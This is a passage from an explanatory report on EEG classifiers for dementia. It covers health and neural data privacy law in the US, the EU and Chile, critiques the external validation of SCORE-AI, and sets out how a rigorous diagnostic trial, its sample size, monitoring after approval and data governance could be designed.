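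The SECURE Data Act, a Republican bill from April 2026, could matter more because it would replace state privacy laws with a national standard. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *Delaware Expands Privacy Law, Charting Path for Other States* (2026) that the bill would stop states from adopting stronger protections as technology changes. Supporters want companies to have one set of rules instead of dozens. Quinlan reports in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (2026) that specialists see almost no chance of a general privacy law passing this year.

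### In a European hospital

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both hospitals and headset companies. It classes health data as a special category, which organisations may process only on grounds listed in the regulation. A hospital can record a patient's EEG and use it for their care. To share the recording for research, the hospital needs the patient's explicit consent or another ground, such as a European or national law that permits the research with safeguards.

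The GDPR also protects inferred information better than most American laws do. In 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that data belong to a special category if they reveal sensitive information, even indirectly. A headset company that calculates a dementia score from an EEG is therefore processing health data, even if it sells the headset for meditation.

Hospitals usually share research recordings under a code. If someone keeps a separate key that links the code to the person's name, the recording is pseudonymised, not anonymous, and the hospital must still treat it as personal data. Data are anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use, considering the cost, time and technology involved. Unlike Safe Harbor, this test cannot be met just by removing a set list of identifiers.

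In September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for everyone who receives them. The case concerned coded comments that an EU agency had sent to a consulting firm. A university without the key might have no reasonable means of identifying the man, but a company that holds headset recordings under his name might be able to identify him. In either case, the hospital must tell him who will receive the data, because it can identify him. If the hospital publishes the recording openly, it can no longer keep it from recipients who have a matching recording.

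HIPAA protects identifiable records for 50 years after a patient's death. The GDPR does not cover people who have died, although national law may protect their data. This difference matters for dementia datasets, which researchers may use long after most of the patients have died.

### The European Health Data Space

Regulation (EU) 2025/327 created the European Health Data Space, which will give researchers and companies a common way to apply for health data. The regulation came into force on 26 March 2025, but its rules on research and other secondary uses apply only from 26 March 2029, or from 26 March 2031 for some kinds of data, including those from clinical trials and research cohorts. As of late 2026, hospitals share EEG recordings under only the GDPR and national law.

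From 2029, a developer of a dementia classifier will be able to apply to a national health data access body for recordings from hospitals. Permitted purposes include scientific research and training, testing and evaluating algorithms, including those in medical devices. If the body grants a permit, the hospital must supply the data, normally within three months. This could make it much easier to test a classifier on patients from several countries, provided the hospitals have stored the EEG signals and not just the written reports.

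The developer will get anonymised data if that is enough for the purpose, and otherwise pseudonymised data without the key that links it to patients. It must work in a secure computing environment and may take out only results that contain no personal data. The regulation forbids the developer from trying to identify patients, and from using the data for marketing or for decisions that harm people, such as refusing them a job or insurance.

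These safeguards are much stronger than those of the public-domain release of the AHEPA recordings, but a classifier that has memorised patient data could still carry it out of the secure environment. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To treat the model as anonymous, a developer has to show that the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant. The membership inference tests described earlier would be one way to check this.

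The man will not have to consent to this use of his EEG. He can opt out at any time without giving a reason, but data already used under an existing permit will not be withdrawn. An opt-out gives researchers a less selective group of patients than a consent form would, which should help them test whether a classifier works for ordinary patients. But someone with advanced dementia may not know they can opt out, so doctors should explain this soon after diagnosis. Hospitals may also continue to share recordings through separate agreements, which the new system's safeguards do not automatically cover.

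### A headset company that lost in court

A court in Chile has enforced such protections against a company. In 2021, Chile amended its constitution to require the law to protect brain activity and information derived from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, later bought an Insight EEG headset from the American company Emotiv. Under the free licence, Emotiv stored his recordings in its cloud, and he could not export them without paying. He also objected that the company could keep data for research after a user closed an account.

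Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms and that it separated users' identities from their EEG data. A lower court rejected his claim, but the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for him on 9 August 2023. It held that consent to use the headset did not cover research, which needed specific consent even if the data were anonymised. It ordered Emotiv to delete his recordings and told the health and customs authorities to check whether the headset met the rules for sale in Chile.

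The court did not let the company avoid the need for consent by removing names, an issue that American state laws leave partly open. However, this was a test case brought by a man with unusual knowledge and motivation, and the court ordered the deletion of only his data. The ruling also did not depend on anyone having identified him from an EEG or used it to harm him.

### Whether neural data needs its own law

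Supporters of separate rules argue that existing law does not cover consumer headsets. Perseus Strategies (2024), a law firm that supported the California amendment, describes consumer neurotechnology as almost entirely unregulated, while HIPAA generally covers medical recordings. Colorado's legislators also argued that headset users cannot choose which information to disclose and may not know what others will later be able to decode from the recording. Someone who buys a headset to improve their concentration could therefore give a company evidence of a disease they do not know they have.

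Critics object that the source of data is a poor measure of its danger. Cooley's *The MIND Act* (2025) argues that neural data alone is often benign. For instance, the steadiness of a headset-controlled cursor may reveal little about the user's health. Strict consent rules could then burden harmless products and small companies. Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, supports protecting neural data but considers this far from sufficient, because companies can learn a great deal about the mind from other data. Solove also criticises definitions limited to the central nervous system. Vermont's and Connecticut's definitions would exclude data from a wristband that reads nerve signals in the arm.

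Dementia supports Solove's objection because speech may also reveal the disease, as the voice-based classifier discussed earlier suggests. A company could run such a classifier on ordinary phone calls without collecting any neural data. If a law protected only EEG data, a company would need the man's consent to record his EEG with the headset but not necessarily to analyze his voice.

This is a good reason to regulate the inference of disease from any source, but the recording itself still needs rules. A rule about inferences applies only once someone has inferred something, and by then a company may have sold the recording or lost it in a breach. Delaware's amendment covers both, requiring consent for neural data and treating inferences from other data as sensitive when a company uses them to reveal a sensitive trait. The Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which UNESCO's member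 states adopted in November 2025, also calls for protection of neural data and of other data that can reveal mental states, but it does not bind governments.

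## What an adequate external test would require

A hospital can comply with every privacy law and still use a classifier that misdiagnoses its patients. External validation can reveal such errors, but Miltiadous and colleagues cite research that found it in fewer than 4% of medical AI studies.

Researchers set a good example of external testing with SCORE-AI, which interprets routine clinical EEGs, mainly to help doctors diagnose epilepsy. They tested it at a hospital that supplied none of its training data.

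### How researchers tested SCORE-AI

SCORE-AI classifies an EEG recording as normal or abnormal and checks for four types of abnormality. Two are epileptiform, such as spikes, and suggest epilepsy, while the other two are non-epileptiform and mostly slowing. Within each pair, one type affects a single area of the brain and the other affects much of it. Its developers trained SCORE-AI on 30,493 recordings annotated by 17 experts, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Improving the Management of People With Epilepsy* (Ryvlin, Beniczky and colleagues, 2026).

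*Generalizability of electroencephalographic interpretation using artificial intelligence* (Mansilla, Tveit and colleagues, 2024) tested the frozen model on 104 patients from the Montreal Neurological Institute and Hospital. The patients were 16 to 91 years old, with a median age of 38.6. The hospital used a make of EEG machine that the developers had not used. Half of the recordings were normal, and the other half came from 13 patients with each type of abnormality.

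The reference diagnosis is the best part of the design. According to the study's registry entry, ISRCTN's *AI for epilepsy classification* (2024), doctors had recorded the patients' attacks during a hospital stay and so knew whether these were epileptic seizures. For the non-epileptiform groups, the researchers used medical charts. Three neurologists interpreted the same EEGs without this information. Because the reference did not depend on the neurologists' readings, the model could in principle have outperformed them.

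SCORE-AI had an accuracy of 92% (95% interval 90–94%) and the experts 94% (92–96%), which was not a significant difference. But these intervals are too narrow for a sample of 104 patients, which would give a margin of about five points either way. They fit 520 decisions, if each patient's EEG was judged once as normal or not and once for each of four types of abnormality. If the researchers counted this way, calling every EEG normal would score 80%, because each type is absent in seven of every eight patients. Compared with that, an accuracy of 92% is still good, but less impressive than it looks.

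SCORE-AI wrongly classified seven recordings in an analysis of 52 people, apparently those with normal EEGs. Four were among the 14 people (29%) with normal variants, harmless patterns that can resemble an abnormality, and three were among the other 38 (8%). Mansilla and colleagues conclude that SCORE-AI performed well regardless of normal variants, but these error rates hardly support that, even though the difference was not significant (p = 0.07).

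The patients were also easier to classify than those in ordinary practice. The researchers screened consecutive patients until they had filled a quota for each group, and excluded anyone with two conditions or too little clinical information. For patients with an abnormality, a neurologist chose a recording that contained it.

Holberg EEG, which developed SCORE-AI, later tested the same model on 80 long recordings from hospitals and patients' homes (summary on the FDA website, 2025). Three experts identified diffuse slowing, the abnormality most relevant to dementia, in 25 of the recordings, and the model detected it in 17 of those. In an earlier test on routine EEGs, it had detected 21 of 24 cases. The intervals for the two detection rates overlap, so the difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason to test again when an unchanged model is put to a new use.

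SCORE-AI is now in clinical use. Ryvlin and colleagues, who include several of its developers, report approvals in the United States, the European Union and Australia. HospiMedica's *AI Tool Automates EEG Analysis and Flags Clinically Relevant Abnormalities* (July 2026) reported that Natus had added SCORE-AI to its EEG software. The US clearance requires a qualified professional to review the EEG, and the software does not give a diagnosis.

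### What carries over to dementia

A dementia trial should follow the SCORE-AI study in using a frozen model, unfamiliar equipment, a blinded comparison and an independent reference diagnosis. SCORE-AI's 92% accuracy does not carry over to dementia classifiers, because describing what is in a recording is easier than inferring the cause of a patient's symptoms. EEG slowing alone is a poor guide to that cause.

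A dementia classifier should also have to improve on what a doctor concludes from the history, examination and a short cognitive test. Matching neurologists who read only the EEG would prove little, because they can see a spike on an EEG but cannot diagnose Alzheimer's disease from it alone.

Daniel Friedman of NYU Langone, an outside expert quoted in MDedge's *AI Matches Expert Interpretation of Routine EEGs*, points out that specialty centres record EEGs to a high technical standard, while less skilled staff make most of the world's recordings. Wesley Kerr of the University of Pittsburgh, another outside expert quoted there, wants much larger studies, including studies of neurologists using SCORE-AI, because the Montreal study tested the model by itself. Both criticisms apply even more to a dementia test meant for places with few specialists.

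A headset with only a few electrodes would need its own trial. *From prehospital care to the emergency department*, a review of rapid EEG, notes that the Montreal result does not show that SCORE-AI works on recordings with fewer electrodes.

### Designing the trial

Suppose a company has a classifier meant to help memory clinics decide whether Alzheimer's disease is causing a patient's symptoms. Before recruitment for the test starts, the company should deposit the exact version with an independent group, including the software that cleans the EEG, the cut-off and the rules for rejecting a recording. Otherwise someone could make almost any classifier look better by adjusting the cut-off after seeing the results.

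The researchers should also register their plan before they start. Holberg EEG submitted the registration for its original test of SCORE-AI, ISRCTN's *Evaluation of autoSCORE* (2022), on the day the study ended. The Montreal researchers registered theirs 15 months after the study began. Readers therefore cannot rule out that either group changed its plan, though late registration does not mean that either did.

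The clinics should invite every new patient with memory complaints, including those with depression, previous strokes or several illnesses, and record how many refuse. Recruiting clear cases and healthy volunteers instead would be quicker but would repeat the main weakness of the AHEPA dataset.

Every participant needs a reference diagnosis made by the same procedure, whatever the EEG shows. A panel of specialists could combine the history, cognitive tests, amyloid and tau results, and a year of follow-up, without seeing the EEG or the classifier's score. Biomarkers alone are not enough, because amyloid may not be causing the symptoms.

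Giving the full reference assessment mainly to people with a positive EEG saves money but can badly distort the results. Suppose researchers test a classifier with 80% sensitivity and specificity on 820 patients, 246 of whom have Alzheimer's disease. If everyone with a positive result gets the assessment but only a tenth of those with a negative result do, the researchers will confirm all of the roughly 197 correct detections but find only about five of the 49 missed cases. Sensitivity will appear to be 98% and specificity only 29%.

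Each clinic should use its own EEG machine and its usual staff, and note the equipment and software version. The researchers also have to count failed recordings. Confused or restless patients are probably harder to record, so leaving out failures could remove the people for whom the test works worst. Suppose 20 of the 246 patients have unusable recordings and the classifier flags 181 of the other 226. Its sensitivity is 80% if the failures are excluded and 74% if they count as missed cases. The researchers should report both figures.

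Doctors should write down a diagnosis before they see the classifier's score and another afterwards. The trial can then measure how many wrong diagnoses they correct and how many correct ones they change to wrong ones.

### How many people it needs

To estimate a proportion *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, a trial needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

people. For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of five points, this gives 3.84 × 0.16 ÷ 0.0025, or 246. Only people with the disease count towards sensitivity, so the number to recruit depends on how common it is.

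| Share of recruits with the disease | Recruits needed for 246 cases |
|---|---|
| 50% | 492 |
| 30% | 820 |
| 10% | 2,460 |
| 5% | 4,920 |

At a memory clinic where 30% of patients have the disease, the 820 recruits would include 574 people without it, enough to estimate a specificity of 80% to within about 3.3 percentage points. If 15% of recruits leave before receiving a reference diagnosis, the trial needs to recruit about 965 people.

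The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people tested, so halving it takes four times as many people. The Montreal registration gets this wrong by giving an expected error of 10% with 100 patients and 5% with 200. The second figure should be about 6%, even if half of the patients are normal and half abnormal.

A trial large enough to estimate sensitivity precisely may still be too small to show that a classifier meets a required minimum. If a regulator wants the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity to be above 75%, a classifier whose true sensitivity is 80% would pass only about half the time with 246 cases. To pass more reliably, the company would need a larger trial or a better classifier.

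Judging the classifier separately in women and men to the same precision requires 246 people of each sex with the disease. If the trial recruits equal numbers of women and men, it needs about 1,640 people. The same people can also count towards two age groups of equal size. For a group that makes up 10% of patients, however, the clinics would have to recruit 8,200 people or seek out members of that group. Even with 246 cases of each sex, the difference in sensitivity between men and women would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

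The number of clinics matters as well, because the types of error varied so much in the five-country study. If eight clinics share the 820 recruits equally, each has about 31 people with the disease, and its sensitivity estimate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That would reveal a very large drop in sensitivity at one clinic but could easily miss a ten-point drop.

### What reporting guidelines ask for

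Three tools can help readers find weaknesses in such a trial. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report about any prediction model. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) covers diagnostic tests that use AI. PROBAST+AI helps reviewers judge a study's risk of bias.

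EEG studies of dementia often leave out what TRIPOD+AI asks for, partly because they reuse public datasets.

| What TRIPOD+AI asks for | Common problem in EEG studies |
|---|---|
| A reason why the number of people is sufficient | Researchers use however many people the dataset has |
| The flow of participants through the study | The dataset lists only people with usable recordings |
| Results with intervals for key subgroups | The paper gives one overall accuracy, sometimes per segment |
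| Differences in performance between centres | All the recordings come from one hospital |
| A plan for poor-quality input in clinical use | Researchers discard bad segments without testing what a clinic should do |

STARD-AI builds on STARD 2015, a general checklist for diagnostic tests. According to *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer*, the older checklist covers the definition and timing of the test and the reference diagnosis, and recommends a diagram of patient flow. Timing matters in dementia because a patient may get worse or start a new medicine between the EEG and the final diagnosis.

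Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline, does not measure quality. A paper could follow every item and still compare people with severe dementia to people in perfect health. PROBAST+AI is more useful for this problem. It has 34 questions, 18 of them about testing a model, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*. The questions cover whether the participants are representative, whether the sample is large enough and whether data leakage is likely, according to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*. Most AHEPA studies would probably do badly on representativeness and sample size, even those that split their data properly.

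These tools also encourage researchers to check calibration, which means checking whether predicted probabilities match how often predictions are correct. This is easily confused with a weaker test. Holberg EEG showed only that SCORE-AI's markers were correct more often when their probabilities were higher. Markers with a probability of 90–100% were correct 83% of the time, so their probabilities were too high by at least seven percentage points.

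### Checks after approval

Huang and colleagues distinguish six ways in which a model for detecting Alzheimer's disease may have to generalise. Most studies test whether a model works with different equipment, and fewer test whether it works at other sites. Researchers seldom test whether it still works years later or fits into a clinic's routine. A trial before approval cannot fully establish either of these, so clinics have to keep checking both.

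Before first use, a clinic could run the classifier on about 200 of its own patients without showing doctors the scores. If 60 of those patients had the disease, the clinic could estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within ten percentage points. This estimate is rough, but it would reveal a cut-off that is badly wrong for the clinic. *From prehospital care to the emergency department* treats such local validation as a condition for responsible use, along with recalibration and later surveillance.

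After that, the clinic can monitor the share of patients the classifier flags. With 30% prevalence and 80% sensitivity and specificity, it should flag 38% of them. If a new amplifier lowers specificity to 60%, the share rises to 52%. A clinic that tests 100 patients a month and investigates any share more than three standard deviations from 38% would have slightly less than an even chance of noticing the change in the first month, and about a 97% chance with three months of results combined.

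By then, about 42 extra people without the disease would have had a positive result. The clinic would do better to record 20 volunteers on both the old and new amplifiers on the same day and compare their scores before switching. It should do the same after a software update that changes the filters.

Counting positive results can also miss a serious failure. If sensitivity fell to 60% and specificity to about 71%, the classifier would still flag 38% of patients. The clinic therefore needs to regularly compare a random sample of scores, including those of people the classifier cleared, with final diagnoses.

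The software should also give no score when a recording is too noisy or too short, or comes from equipment or an age group outside the trial. Doctors may find a missing score frustrating, but an unreliable one is worse. The company must report how often the software gives no score, because leaving out difficult patients can make a classifier seem more accurate.

SCORE-AI is locked, meaning it does not learn from the recordings it analyses. A dementia classifier should be locked too, so that its behaviour changes only when the company releases a new version. The company should explain the reason for each update, test the new version on patients whose data it did not use for the update, and let clinics return to the old one. The company also needs new test patients periodically, because repeated testing on the same people gradually turns their recordings into training data. The FDA reminded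 Holberg EEG that the company must review, approve and document design changes whether or not they need a new FDA review.

### A record of who can use the data

A trial like this would create a collection of EEGs linked to biomarkers and diagnoses, which would be valuable but would also pose a serious privacy risk. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should publish a short plan for handling the data.

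| Subject | What the record should settle |
|---|---|
| Access | Which people can open the recordings, where they can do so, and who checks the access log |
| Consent | Separate choices about the trial, later research and use by companies, and what happens if a patient loses the ability to decide |
| Retention | When the hospital will delete the recordings and the key that links them to names |
| Vendor use | Whether the company may keep copies or train other products on the data |
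| Withdrawal | Until what point a patient can have the data removed |
| Missing groups | Who declined, who could not take part, and why |

The last row comes from international recommendations on medical datasets, which HTN's *Research study involving 350 experts from 58 countries offers recommendations* (2025) summarises. The recommendations also include providing a plain-language summary and stating what people were told about the use of their data.

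The two SCORE-AI tests handled data differently. For the Montreal test, the hospital gave de-identified recordings to Holberg EEG for that project only. The researchers' ethics approval did not cover releasing the raw data, so they promised instead to share the features needed to reproduce the results. For the original test, the researchers offered to share the EEGs on request for ten years, for non-commercial research with ethics approval. According to the registration, patients did not need to consent because the data were de-identified.

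The Montreal approach is safer for a dementia trial, but the limit on the company should be in a contract. Ideally, the company would not receive the recordings, and an independent group would run the deposited classifier inside the hospital's system. The hospital should keep the recordings after the trial ends, because it may need them to investigate errors or test an update. Keeping them for ten years might be reasonable if patients agree and the hospital reviews during that time whether it still needs them.

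### Whether the trial would cost too much

The classifier can be a cheap test even if its trial requires hundreds of biomarker tests, because the trial happens once and clinics may use the classifier for years. Suppose the trial costs $5,000 per participant, or $4.1 million for 820 people. Spread over a million uses of the classifier, that is about $4 per use. At the false-positive rate in the earlier screening example, those million uses would wrongly flag 171,000 people. At $500 each, their follow-up appointments would cost about $86 million.

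Researchers could also make the trial cheaper by giving everyone a blood test and reserving amyloid scans for unclear results. In the study of C2N's blood test described earlier, about 17% of people had intermediate results. At that rate, the trial would need about 142 scans instead of 820. Some clear results will be wrong, so the researchers should also scan a random sample of the people who receive them.

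Researchers could also run the trial in stages, so that most weak classifiers never reach the expensive part. For example, they could stop if the classifier detects the disease in 39 or fewer of the first 60 people who have it. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 80% would fail this check less than 1% of the time, while one with a sensitivity of 60% would fail about four times in five.

Several companies could share the cost by submitting frozen classifiers to the same trial. *SzCORE as a benchmark* (Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar approach in epilepsy research, a competition in which teams submitted seizure-detection models for testing on a private set of 4,360 hours of EEG from 65 people. A dementia version could compare the classifiers with each other and with a short cognitive test, while keeping the recordings in one place.

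The cost of the shared trial is an obstacle for small companies and for countries with few scanners, so public funders may have to pay for it. If nobody will pay, the classifier can remain a research tool. A low price per test does not justify using the classifier on patients before anyone knows how often it is wrong.
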